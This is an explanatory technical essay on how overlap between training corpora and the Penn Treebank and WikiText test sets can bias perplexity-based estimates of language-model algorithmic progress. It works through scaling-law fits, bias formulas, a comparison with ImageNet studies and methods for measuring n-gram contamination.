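# How changing training corpora and test sets bias perplexity-based estimates of language-model efficiency

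## How efficiency gains are read from perplexity scores

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Since the early 2010s the best language models have been neural networks, which learn those probabilities from a large body of writing called the training corpus. Models of the 2020s predict text far better than those of 2012 because developers train bigger networks on more text with more computing power, and because better methods produce a better model from the same amount of computing. Researchers call the gain from better methods algorithmic progress, and forecasts of AI's future depend partly on how fast it happens.

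Researchers estimate efficiency gains by comparing the perplexity of old and new models on the same held-out test text. They credit better methods with any improvement that growth in model size and training data doesn't explain. But the models were trained on different corpora, some of which contained the test text or similar writing, and different teams scored their models under different rules. A change in corpus or scoring rule can improve a model's score without any advance in method, and estimates based on such scores will then misstate the rate of progress.

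### Loss and perplexity

A language model works through a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the text then shows which token actually came next. If the model gave that token the probability $p_i$, and the text has $n$ tokens, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

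$L$ is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability per token, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91. Their average, the loss, is 2.07 nats, which gives a perplexity of 7.95. On average, its uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about eight equally likely tokens. If a second model gives the first three tokens the same probabilities but the last one 0.2, its loss is 1.50 nats and its perplexity is 4.47. A tenfold increase in the probability of one token in four has cut the perplexity by 44%. Because the score is an average over tokens, a few stretches that a model predicts unusually well can lower the perplexity of the whole text.

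*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity et al., 2016) lists perplexities on the Penn Treebank test set, which consists of newspaper articles. A 2012 model based on counts of five-word sequences scores 141.2, and the paper's own neural network scores 70.9. This roughly halves the perplexity and lowers the loss from 4.95 to 4.26 nats. Halving the perplexity always lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of 2. The older model had an estimated 2 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the newer one had 21 million, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better method from that of a bigger model. Both models learned from the same text. The Penn Treebank came with its own training set, and researchers who reported results on it in those years generally trained only on that set.

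### Three benchmarks, two test texts

The Penn Treebank began as a resource for linguists. According to Taylor, Marcus and Santorini's overview, the project tagged about 7 million words for part of speech between 1989 and 1996, from sources including IBM computer manuals, nursing notes and transcribed telephone conversations. Language modellers use only the newspaper portion, about a million words from the Wall Street Journal of 1989. According to the catalogue entry for *Treebank-3* (Marcus, Santorini and colleagues, 1999), the project picked 2,499 stories from a three-year collection of 98,732. It picked them for syntactic annotation, which has little to do with next-word prediction.

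In 2010, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues prepared the reduced version that became standard for perplexity. They lowercased every word, replaced numbers with the letter N and removed the punctuation. They kept only the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced all others with a single unknown-word marker, which accounts for 4.8% of the tokens.

Merity and colleagues at MetaMind, a Salesforce company, thought the processed Penn Treebank was unrealistic and too small. The larger collections either had restrictive licences or, like the One Billion Word Benchmark, had their sentences in random order, which made it impossible to test whether a model can use information from several paragraphs earlier. So they built WikiText from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated Good (23,805 articles) or Featured (4,790). They removed sections made up mainly of lists, replaced each mathematical formula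 with a marker, and dropped words that occurred fewer than three times. They released two versions: WikiText-103, which has all the articles and over 100 million training tokens, and WikiText-2, which has 600 training articles. *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset* describes WikiText-2 as an attempt to stay close to the Penn Treebank in size, and notes that both versions keep the capital letters, numbers and punctuation that the Treebank version lost.

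| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Wall Street Journal, 1989 | Wikipedia, Good and Featured articles | Wikipedia, Good and Featured articles |
| Training tokens | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 |
| Test tokens | 82,431 | 245,569 | 245,569 |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Share of unknown-word markers | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The two WikiText columns show the same test figures because both test sets contain the same 60 articles and differ only in vocabulary. The three benchmarks therefore use only two distinct test texts, which total 328,000 tokens.

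A model's perplexity on one benchmark is a poor guide to its perplexity on another. Merity and colleagues list a recurrent network (one that carries a running summary of the text from word to word) with a perplexity of 79.7 on the Penn Treebank. An implementation of the same design scored worse, at 96.3, on WikiText-2, which has three times the vocabulary and covers a much wider range of subjects. Comparisons across years therefore have to use a single benchmark or give each benchmark its own baseline.

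These texts have stayed in use mostly because people already used them. WikiText's makers issued it in the Penn Treebank's file format so that existing software would run on it unchanged. Researchers then needed the old benchmarks to compare new models with earlier ones, so the record of scores grew. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used that record for their estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a paper mainly from the research organisation Epoch AI, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In the preprint, they say they chose the texts for the quality of the writing and for the continuity that long-established benchmarks provide between old and new models.

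### Effective compute

A drop in perplexity, such as from 30 to 27, is hard to interpret as a rate of progress, so Ho and colleagues convert it into computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which for these networks is roughly six per parameter per training token. Effective compute is the training compute an older method would need to reach the same loss as a newer method.

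Suppose a 2018 method needs $10^{20}$ operations to reach a certain loss and a 2020 method needs a quarter as many. Matching the 2020 method with the 2018 one would take four times as much compute, so better methods have multiplied effective compute by four. That is two doublings in 24 months, or a doubling time of 12 months. Equivalently, the compute required for a fixed loss halves every 12 months.

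One can measure efficiency gains directly by finding later models that match an earlier one's perplexity and comparing the compute used to train them. Ho and colleagues tried this with two transformer language models as references. (The transformer is the network design, introduced in 2017, that nearly all large language models since have used.) The estimated doubling time for efficiency was 11.7 months with Megatron-LM as the reference and 16.6 months with a later model, ALiBi. They put little weight on either figure because the result depends on the choice of reference model, and few later models both match the reference and have a known training compute. They rely instead on a formula fitted to all the models at once.

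### The augmented scaling law

The formula starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 alongside a model called Chinchilla:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the size of the training corpus in tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, the uncertainty in the text that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, which shrinks as $N$ grows. The third is the loss added by finite data, which shrinks as $D$ grows. The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are estimated by fitting the law to observed losses.

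Nothing in this law refers to the calendar. A network from 2013 and one from 2023 with equal $N$ and equal $D$ would have to have equal loss. Ho and colleagues add the calendar by supposing that better methods act as though they enlarged the model and the corpus. For a model published in year $Y$, with $Y_0$ as a reference year, they define effective parameters and effective data:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}.$$

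Here $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are yearly growth rates. If $\beta'$ were 0.69, a corpus of one billion tokens would do the work of two billion a year later. Putting the effective quantities where $N$ and $D$ used to stand gives the augmented scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_{\text{param}}}}\, e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta_{\text{data}}}}\, e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)},$$

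with $\alpha' = \alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha_{\text{param}}$ and $\beta' = \beta_{\text{year}}/\beta_{\text{data}}$. The two exponential factors are the date terms. Each shrinks one of the penalties by a constant percentage a year, and Ho and colleagues read that shrinkage as algorithmic progress. Nobody observes effective data. It is a translation: the fit finds how much lower the losses of later models are than their $N$ and $D$ would predict, and the law then converts the difference into tokens.

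In their preferred version, model 7, $A$ and $B$ take separate values for each of the three benchmarks, while the exponents and date terms are shared. They also set $E$ to zero because their data give a poor estimate of it. Including it changes little (the doubling time falls from 6.1 to 5.4 months).

The doubling time follows from the coefficients. Effective data have doubled when $e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)} = 2$, which happens after

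$$T_D = \frac{\beta_{\text{data}}}{\beta_{\text{year}}}\ln 2 \quad\text{years, and likewise}\quad T_N = \frac{\alpha_{\text{param}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}}}\ln 2.$$

Compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. A doubling time is inversely proportional to a growth rate, hence

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}.$$

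If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

The published coefficients look nothing like that even-handed example. For data, $\beta_{\text{data}}$ is 0.030 and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ is 0.038, which gives

$$T_D = \frac{0.030}{0.038} \times 0.693 \approx 0.547 \text{ years} \approx 6.6 \text{ months}.$$

For parameters, $\alpha_{\text{param}}$ is 0.083 and $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ is −0.001. Taken literally, networks made slightly worse use of their parameters as the years went by, to the tune of about 1% a year, which is as good as nothing. So the combined doubling time is also about 6.6 months, and on these coefficients practically the whole of algorithmic progress sits in the data term. (The published median is 6.1 months. Rounding explains only a small part of the gap; the rest is presumably there because 6.1 is the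 median over many refits on resampled data, which need not equal the ratio of two central coefficients.)

The evidence only weakly places the gain in the data term. Across the refits, $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ tends to be high when $\beta_{\text{year}}$ is low, so the same overall improvement can shift from one term to the other. Ho and colleagues report that neither date coefficient is statistically significant at the 5% level by itself, and that only the combined rate for compute is. Still, when they break down the improvement from one well-known model to another, the share from parameter efficiency is almost always zero.

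Under the law, a fall in loss can come from scale or from algorithmic progress. On WikiText-103, the smallest values of $N$ and $D$ in the dataset give a predicted loss of 4.67 nats in the reference year, a perplexity of about 107. Making the model and the corpus each a thousand times larger lowers the perplexity to about 24, entirely through scale. Publishing a model of that larger size five years later, with a corpus of the same size, lowers it to about 18. This second drop, of 0.3 nats, is the algorithmic progress, and it comes entirely from the date factor on the data term, which cuts that term by 3.7% a year. To get the same yearly cut by collecting more text, a developer would need about 3.5 times as many tokens each year, because with an exponent as small as 0.030, extra data reduce the term very little.

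### The data and the results

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models with reported perplexities on the three benchmarks, from around 200 papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. The fit required a token-level test perplexity, a publication date, a parameter count and a training-set size for each model. About 231 models qualified, spanning 2012 to 2023, of which 103 were transformers and most of the others recurrent networks. They then kept at most three models per paper so that no single paper would dominate, which removed about 50 more. They excluded models that look up text in a database or keep a cache, and models that had been compressed or trained on another model's outputs, because they expected such systems to scale differently.

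The researchers compared 15 forms of the law at six settings of a penalty on large coefficients, about 90 combinations. They tested each combination by dropping one model at a time, fitting the law to the others and checking how well it predicted the missing one. The preferred form accounts for about 91% of the variance in such predictions. Another form did slightly better, but it has more coefficients and gives each benchmark its own rate of progress, and the researchers wanted a single rate.

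In the preferred model of Ho and colleagues, the median doubling time of effective compute is 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooled across the different forms of the law, the median is 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. This pooled interval is labeled 95% in the main text but 90% in the abstract and an appendix. The abstract rounds the finding to a halving of required compute "approximately every 8 months". The March 2024 preprint gave 8.4 months for the preferred model, before a second pass through the data revealed errors.

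The central estimates are much faster than the two-year doubling time of Moore's law for computer hardware, a comparison Epoch AI makes in its summary of the preprint. A doubling time of 6.1 months multiplies effective compute by 3.9 a year, and one of 7.5 months by 3.0. The pooled interval is wide, though, ranging from 1.4-fold a year to well over a hundredfold, and Ho and colleagues distrust the fast end.

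Small differences in the doubling time compound over several years. Using its pooled estimate, "Algorithmic progress in language models" calculates that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. A doubling time of 6.1 months would give a factor above 200,000 over the same nine years. The paper adds that no pair of models in its dataset shows a gain of even 10,000 times, so the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation from the fitted rate. It attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and corpora and 5 to 40% to better methods.

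They also estimated the transformer's effect separately, by multiplying its predicted loss in the scaling law by a constant below one. Transformers had 5.4% lower loss than other designs of the same size, date and training data. That reduction is equivalent to a 9.6-fold increase in compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), or close to a quarter of all algorithmic progress in the period. Any small reduction in loss converts to a large increase in compute in this way, whatever caused the reduction.

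There is good evidence that a model's publication date helps predict its loss, even when its size and the size of its corpus are known. When Ho and colleagues fitted the same law without date terms, the squared error of its predictions for left-out models was about 0.063 at best, compared with 0.047 with them. But publication date stands in for everything that changed over the decade and that $N$ and $D$ leave out. $D$ only counts tokens, so the law treats a million tokens of Wikipedia the same as a million tokens of forum posts, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their fit cannot distinguish better data from better use of data. This hardly mattered among the early Penn Treebank models, since they shared a training text. Across the dataset, however, many early models were trained only on a benchmark's own training part, whereas later ones generally learned from much larger corpora that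 their developers had put together. The date terms may therefore reflect changes in training text as well as better methods.

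## How a change of training text can pass for better methods

Among the things that the date terms may have picked up is overlap, meaning any copying or resemblance between a model's training corpus and the test text. It can be leakage, where passages of the test text sit in the corpus, or domain match, where the corpus only has writing of the same source or genre. If overlap grew over the years, it is a confounder: something that changes with time and also lowers measured loss, so that its effect looks like the effect of better methods. The argument that it has inflated the estimates goes like this:

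1. Of two models with the same number of parameters and the same amount of training text, the later one usually learned from text that overlaps more with the test text.
2. Overlap lowers the test loss, whatever the method.
3. The fitted law has no variable for overlap, so the effect of overlap ends up in the date terms.

Therefore the estimated rate of progress is too fast.

### Where the argument could fail

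The claim that overlap rose is the least certain part. A 2017 model trained only on WikiText's training articles had seen text chosen in exactly the same way as the test articles, so its training domain matched the test set about as closely as possible without copying. A later model trained on a broad sample of the web had a worse match. For this reason, Ho and colleagues call the direction of the effect "somewhat ambiguous". They also describe a change that would have raised overlap. Some of the first large corpora, including the one behind OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), lacked Wikipedia, which became a common ingredient only afterwards. Overlap may therefore have fallen in some years and risen in others, and leakage may have risen while domain match fell.

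Training text that overlaps with the test set very likely lowers loss more than other text does. In one comparison that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a corpus of fixed size lowered a model's WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. But the benefit may well depend on the method. If bigger models retain more of a passage they have seen once, the benefit of overlap grows with model size, and the fit will assign some of it to $N$ instead of the date.

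The law has no variable for overlap. Ho and colleagues define twenty versions of it, some only for comparison. Across these versions, the variables are parameter count, corpus size, date, benchmark, network type, vocabulary size and the number of passes over the training data. None describes what text the model was trained on. Even so, overlap would not affect the date terms if parameter count and corpus size together predicted it perfectly.

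One can also accept all three premises but object to the conclusion, on the grounds that choosing better training text is a real advance. The preprint by Ho and colleagues openly includes data quality in what it measures. One of its authors went further in a later Epoch AI newsletter post, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, preferring the name "software progress" and suggesting that most of it may come from better data. But a corpus can improve a WikiText score either by making the model better at predicting text in general, which is progress, or by making it better at predicting Wikipedia in particular. Only the gain that doesn't carry over to other text is a bias. The two are hard to separate in practice, since training on encyclopedia text presumably also helps a model predict other kinds of text.

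### The size and direction of the bias

Suppose the true relation is

$$L = g(N, D) - \gamma Y - \delta O,$$

where $Y$ is the year, $O$ is overlap on some numerical scale, $\gamma$ is the yearly fall in loss due to better methods, and $\delta$ is the fall in loss for each unit of overlap. The function $g$ covers the effect of scale. Researchers have no column for $O$ in their data, so they fit $L = g(N,D) - \gamma Y$. To see what they get, split overlap into three parts:

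$$O = h(N, D) + \lambda Y + u.$$

Here $h$ is the part that model size and corpus size predict, $\lambda$ is the yearly rise in overlap once $N$ and $D$ are held fixed, and $u$ is whatever remains, which has no relation to size or date. Substituting gives

$$L = \big[g(N,D) - \delta\, h(N,D)\big] - (\gamma + \delta\lambda)\,Y - \delta u.$$

The last term only adds noise, so with enough data the estimate of $\gamma$ tends to $\gamma + \delta\lambda$. The bias is the product $\delta\lambda$, so it matters only if overlap both changed over time and noticeably affects loss. If overlap fell over time, $\lambda$ is negative and the estimate of $\gamma$ is too low.

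The preferred law has separate constants for each benchmark, which remove average differences between benchmarks. If Wikipedia articles are easier to predict than newspaper articles, or if training corpora have on average contained more of one than of the other, the constants absorb the difference. They also prevent a false trend from arising merely because researchers moved from the Penn Treebank to WikiText over the years. But overlap depends on both the training corpus and the test text, so it differs between models scored on the same benchmark, and the constants don't remove that variation. Suppose half the WikiText models have an overlap of 0 and the other half, all of them later, have an overlap of 1. The constant removes the average of 0.5 and leaves −0.5 for the early models and +0.5 for the late ones, so the gap between them is still 1. A separate constant for each year would remove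 the trend in overlap, but it would also remove all the algorithmic progress.

Controlling for $D$ does more. A bigger sweep of the web has more chances to include a given test passage, so leakage should grow with corpus size, and the term $h$ then soaks up part of the effect. However, the part that it soaks up does not just vanish. The rate of progress is a ratio: the date coefficient divided by the coefficient that says how much extra data help. To see what happens to the ratio, leave model size aside and let loss fall by $\beta$ for each unit of $\ln D$, while overlap rises by $\mu$ for each unit of $\ln D$. The estimated rate then tends to

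$$\frac{\gamma + \delta\lambda}{\beta + \delta\mu}.$$

If overlap rises with corpus size alone, $\lambda$ is zero and $\mu$ is positive, so the fit overstates the value of data and underestimates the rate of progress. If larger corpora have less overlap, $\mu$ is negative, and the fit overestimates the rate of progress even when overlap has no separate trend over time. This second case is realistic for domain match, because the smallest corpora in the record are often the benchmarks' own training sets. The three premises are therefore not quite enough for the conclusion when the result is stated in compute. When $\mu$ is positive, the estimate is too fast only if $\lambda/\mu$ exceeds $\gamma/\beta$, that is, if the ratio of overlap's growth over time to its growth with corpus size is larger than the ratio of the gains from better methods to the gains from more data.

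### What a drop in loss is worth in years and compute

Ho and colleagues say that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, which is 0.105 nats. At their preferred doubling time of 6.1 months, effective compute therefore doubles with every 0.054 nats. This gives an exchange rate for any change in loss, whatever its cause:

| Drop in loss (nats) | Drop in perplexity | Counts as this much progress | Counts as this much more compute |
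|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 6 months | 1.9 times |
| 0.1 | 10% | 11 months | 3.6 times |
| 0.2 | 18% | 1.9 years | 13 times |
| 0.4 | 33% | 3.8 years | 180 times |

The rate is only a rough average. Under the law, progress reduces the loss by a proportion, so a large model, which has a lower loss to begin with, sees a smaller drop each year. For the scaled-up WikiText-103 model in the earlier example, five years of progress lowered the loss by 0.3 nats, or 0.06 a year. At that rate, a drop of 0.2 nats would count as more than three years of progress.

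A change in training text needn't happen gradually to affect a yearly rate. Take an invented record with one model a year from 2013 to 2023, all of the same size, with equally large corpora and scored on the same benchmark. Halfway through, developers start adding a source that resembles the test text, and from then on every loss is 0.2 nats lower than it would have been. Number the years from −5 to 5, with 2018 as zero. The slope of a least-squares line is the sum of each year number times its value, divided by the sum of the squared year numbers, so the step adds

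$$\frac{0.2\,(1+2+3+4+5)}{2\,(1+4+9+16+25)} = \frac{0.2 \times 15}{110} = \frac{1.5 \times 0.2}{11} \approx 0.027 \text{ nats a year.}$$

The middle year is numbered zero, so the fitted slope is the same whether the change comes just before or just after it. This slope is more than the 0.02 a year you would get by joining the first point to the last, because a line fitted to a step is steeper than a line drawn between its ends.

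So a one-time change of corpus contributes about a quarter of the 0.105 nats that Ho and colleagues credit to a year of progress. If the same were true of the real data, better methods would account for only 0.078 nats a year. With the value of scale unchanged, the doubling time would lengthen from 6.1 to 8.2 months, and the yearly gain in effective compute would drop from 3.9-fold to 2.7-fold. Over nine years, the gain would be about 9,000-fold instead of more than 200,000-fold.

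Ho and colleagues argue that 10% a year is much more than year-to-year changes in evaluation could plausibly explain. This looks right for the whole trend, because a midpoint step would have to be 0.77 nats to produce all of it, enough to cut perplexity by more than half. But the argument doesn't exclude a step that produces a quarter of the trend, and even a quarter compounds to a lot over nine years.

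The effect also depends on when the step occurs. If only the last three of the eleven models benefit, the same 0.2 nats add 0.022 nats a year to the trend, and if only the last one does, they add 0.009. The effects are the same if all but the first three models benefit, or all but the first. A step distorts a shorter record more. Over five years, a step in the middle adds 0.06 nats a year, which is over half the measured rate. A temporary loss of overlap can make estimated progress too slow. Suppose the invented corpora always contained the helpful source except in 2019 and 2020, roughly the situation of GPT-2. The losses for those two years are then 0.2 nats too high, and because they fall just after the middle of the record, the estimated trend is 0.005 nats a year too slow.

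In the real data, Ho and colleagues have few models from before 2017, so a handful of early scores strongly influence the slope. They tested for a break by letting the doubling time differ before and after a cutoff, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 cutoff showed a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards. However, they consider the test underpowered, and it is designed to detect a change in the rate of progress, whereas adding a new kind of text to the corpus would mostly cause a one-time change in level.

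### Why the ImageNet studies are less exposed

The earliest estimates of this kind were for image recognition, where a shared training set made the problem much smaller. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.28 million labelled photographs. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) took network designs from 2012 to 2019 and trained each from scratch on ImageNet until it matched the 79.1% accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The compute needed fell 44-fold over the seven years, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months.

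Every network in that comparison trained on the same images, so the relation between training and test images could not change, and $\lambda$ is zero by design. Hernandez and Brown could also observe the saving in data directly, whereas Ho and colleagues could only infer it. The most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes over the images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

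Retraining can also misstate the size of an efficiency gain. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly during training often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. If AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes through the data, when it was already within 0.3 points of its final accuracy, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A fixed training set can't prevent these errors, but they aren't caused by differences in training data.

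Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a method much closer to that of the language estimate, which borrows from it. They collected published ImageNet results and fitted a formula with one date term attached to compute and another to data. They estimated that effective compute doubled every nine months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25.4 months. The shared training set protects this estimate only in part. They attribute 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to algorithms, 35% to compute and none to data, since both networks used the same number of images. But BiT-L and the ViT networks drew on larger collections, and in comparisons where one of these is the later network, more data accounts for 12 to 28% of the improvement. For those networks, as for language models, one can ask how closely the additional training data resembles the test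 set.

The progress also appears in different terms of the two regressions. In the image fit, nearly all of it is in the compute term, and the date term for data is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the language fit, practically all of it is in the data term. We would expect this pattern if changes in training text had inflated the language estimate and left the image estimate mostly unaffected. The evidence is weak, however, because small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the language gains from the data term to the parameter term, as Epoch AI notes in the same newsletter post. The overall rate was much more stable.

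### Selection bias is a separate problem

Another criticism of the language estimate is easy to confuse with this one. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the augmented scaling law assigns the same quality of method to every model published on the same date, but some developers have better methods than others. If those developers choose larger or smaller training runs than their rivals, the fit will misestimate the benefit of scale and therefore the rate of progress.

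Whitfill works this out for the data term alone. Let $\epsilon$ be the amount by which a developer's methods are better than the trend for that year. Then

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\epsilon,$$

and a researcher who can't observe $\epsilon$ fits the equation without it. Suppose that developers with better methods also use more data. Loss then falls quickly as corpora grow, partly because of the data and partly because of the methods that come with them, and the fit assigns all of it to the data. The estimate of $\beta$ is too high, and the rate of progress, $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, comes out too low. If developers with better methods get by with less data, the error runs the other way and progress looks too fast. Whitfill proves that the bias has the opposite sign to the covariance between $\ln D$ and $\epsilon$, provided that corpora have grown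 over time, that data and better methods both lower loss, and that the covariance isn't too strongly negative.

The correlation between a company's training data and the quality of its methods could plausibly be positive or negative. A company with a good data pipeline probably has good engineers elsewhere too, while a company that already leads because of its methods has less need of a huge corpus. To estimate the effect's size, Whitfill ran a simulation with the real publication dates and corpus sizes from the language dataset and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fit gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that these figures depend on how much he assumed developers to differ.

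Whitfill also offers a hint about the real direction of the bias. Experiments that hold the method fixed put $\beta$ at about 0.37, but the fit by Ho and colleagues puts it at about 0.04. If the whole gap came from selection, the rate of progress would be overstated by a factor of about nine, and a doubling time of 6.1 months would really be four and a half years. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument". Ho and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the fact that about 80% of their models with known compute fall in a range where steep and shallow scaling laws are hard to tell apart. Changing training text could also contribute. If the models with small corpora were mostly those trained on the benchmark's own articles, they scored better than their corpus size would suggest, and this alone would make extra data look less useful.

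Both biases act through $\beta$, but they have different causes. Whitfill defines $\epsilon$ to be uncorrelated with the year, whereas the bias $\delta\lambda$ exists only because overlap is correlated with it. Training every developer's models on the same kind of text would not remove selection bias, and overlap bias would remain even if all developers in a given year used identical methods and chose their corpus sizes at random. To address selection bias, Whitfill suggests experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or finding an outside influence that changed how much compute developers used but not the quality of their methods. Such an influence would correct for selection in the historical record but not for overlap, because later models would still have learned from different text than earlier ones.

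## Kinds of overlap and how much of each the historical corpora had

Whether later models learned from text closer to the tests depends on the particular corpora. Researchers have measured several of them, but not always for the same kind of overlap. A corpus can overlap with a test text in four ways, which didn't all increase or decrease together.

### From copies to lookalikes

A training corpus may contain one of the 60 articles in the WikiText test set word for word, which is verbatim leakage. Leakage also includes near-copies and quotations, such as a later revision of the article, a website that republished it with small changes, or a news story that copied two sentences from it.

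Other Wikipedia articles are same-source text. They share few or no sentences with the test article, but the same community wrote them under the same style rules. Encyclopedia-like pages from other sites, such as a museum's biography of a painter, are same-genre text. Same-source and same-genre text together make up domain match. For the Penn Treebank, the equivalents are a test story itself, another newspaper's reprint of it, other Wall Street Journal stories from 1989, and business news in general.

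Some text fits more than one category. Wikipedia's editors reuse paragraphs across related articles, such as those on Korean War battles, so a training article on one battle can be same-source text for a test article on another and also leak one of its paragraphs. A 2020 copy of Wikipedia contains WikiText's test articles after years of further edits, so it mostly leaks near-copies.

Leakage helps a model only on the leaked passages, while same-source text can help a little on every sentence of the test.

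### Counting shared word sequences

Most of the published figures are for n-gram overlap. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and a test text of $m$ words has $m-n+1$ of them. If $g_j$ is the $j$-th n-gram of the test text and $C$ is the set of all n-grams in the training corpus, then

$$\text{overlap}_n = \frac{1}{m-n+1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-n+1} \mathbb{1}[\,g_j \in C\,],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for an n-gram that occurs in the corpus and 0 otherwise. It makes no difference whether the n-gram occurs there once or a thousand times.

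Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) used $n=8$ in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2. They reduced all text to lowercase letters, digits and single spaces, then stored the training corpus's 8-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact index that occasionally returns a false match. They kept the rate of false matches below one in 100 million. To check this, they looked up a million generated strings and found no matches.

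This measure can miss paraphrases and copies with small edits. Suppose a test set has the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and carried trains until the flood of 1955", and a web page has the same sentence with "cars" instead of "trains". Twelve of the thirteen words match, but the overlap is zero because all six 8-grams in the sentence include the eighth word, the one that changed.

The benchmarks' own preprocessing lowers measured overlap, just as editing the text would. In the Penn Treebank, the unknown-word marker replaces 4.8% of the tokens. If the markers fell at random, only 67% of the 8-grams and 53% of the 13-grams would be free of them. Even a corpus that contained every test article in its original wording could match no more than those shares, and the replacement of numbers with N would reduce the matches further. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 share their test articles, but WikiText-2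 replaces more of the words with unknown-word markers. Its measured overlap with GPT-2's training corpus is 1.63%, a third lower than the 2.42% for WikiText-103.

The measure also counts matches that mean nothing. "For the first time in the history of" is an 8-gram, and any large corpus will contain it. Chance matches become more common as corpora grow, so a rising figure need not mean rising leakage. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) gives this warning about its own results, since its corpus was almost five times the size of GPT-3's. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, dealt with the problem by looking for the longest stretch that a test passage shares with a corpus and then asking whether coincidence could explain it. If a simple model based on counts of five-word sequences gives a stretch the probability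 $p$, the chance that it turns up at least once among $N$ words is

$$1-(1-p)^{N},$$

and they treated a match as meaningful only if this chance was below 5%. One of their corpora was about 35 times larger than the other, so a match there had to be about 35 times less probable to qualify. Their method still misses paraphrases, as they acknowledge.

Other researchers use different units or thresholds. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes searching the corpus for 50-character strings from each test item. It labels an item clean if fewer than 20% of its strings occur in the corpus, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious in between. Under such a rule, a long test text can be labeled clean even if one of its articles would be dirty when scored separately.

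Another convention is to report the share of test items that have any match, which gives much larger numbers. LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage. Radford and colleagues report that, on average, 1.2% of its 8-grams occur in GPT-2's corpus. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, reports that 1,125 of the 5,153 passages (22%) share at least one n-gram with that model's corpus. The corpora differ too, but the two conventions would give very different figures even for the same corpus. An any-match rule would be useless on WikiText-103, because practically every test article would count as overlapping. The articles average about 4,100 tokens, so at an overlap of 2.42% an average article would have around a hundred matching 8-grams.

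### The benchmarks' own training sets, then WebText

The recurrent networks of the early and middle 2010s mostly learned from the official training set of whichever benchmark their developers reported. Radford and colleagues measured how much of each test set occurs in its own training set, and how much occurs in WebText, the corpus behind GPT-2:

| Share of test 8-grams that occur in | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
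|---|---|---|---|
| the benchmark's own training set | 2.67% | 0.66% | 9.09% |
| WebText | 0.88% | 1.63% | 2.42% |

The official training sets matched the domain of their test sets almost perfectly, and they also had some leakage. Radford and colleagues found that one of WikiText-103's 60 test articles (about 1.7%) is also in its training set. They attribute much of the remaining overlap to paragraphs that Wikipedia's editors reuse.

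The difference in overlap between the two WikiText benchmarks is mostly due to training-set size. WikiText-103's training set is about 50 times larger than WikiText-2's, comes from the same source, and has 14 times the overlap. The Penn Treebank's 2.67% is high for a training set of under a million tokens, but not all of it is copying, because financial reporting is formulaic and sentences about different companies' profits can become identical once every number is replaced with N.

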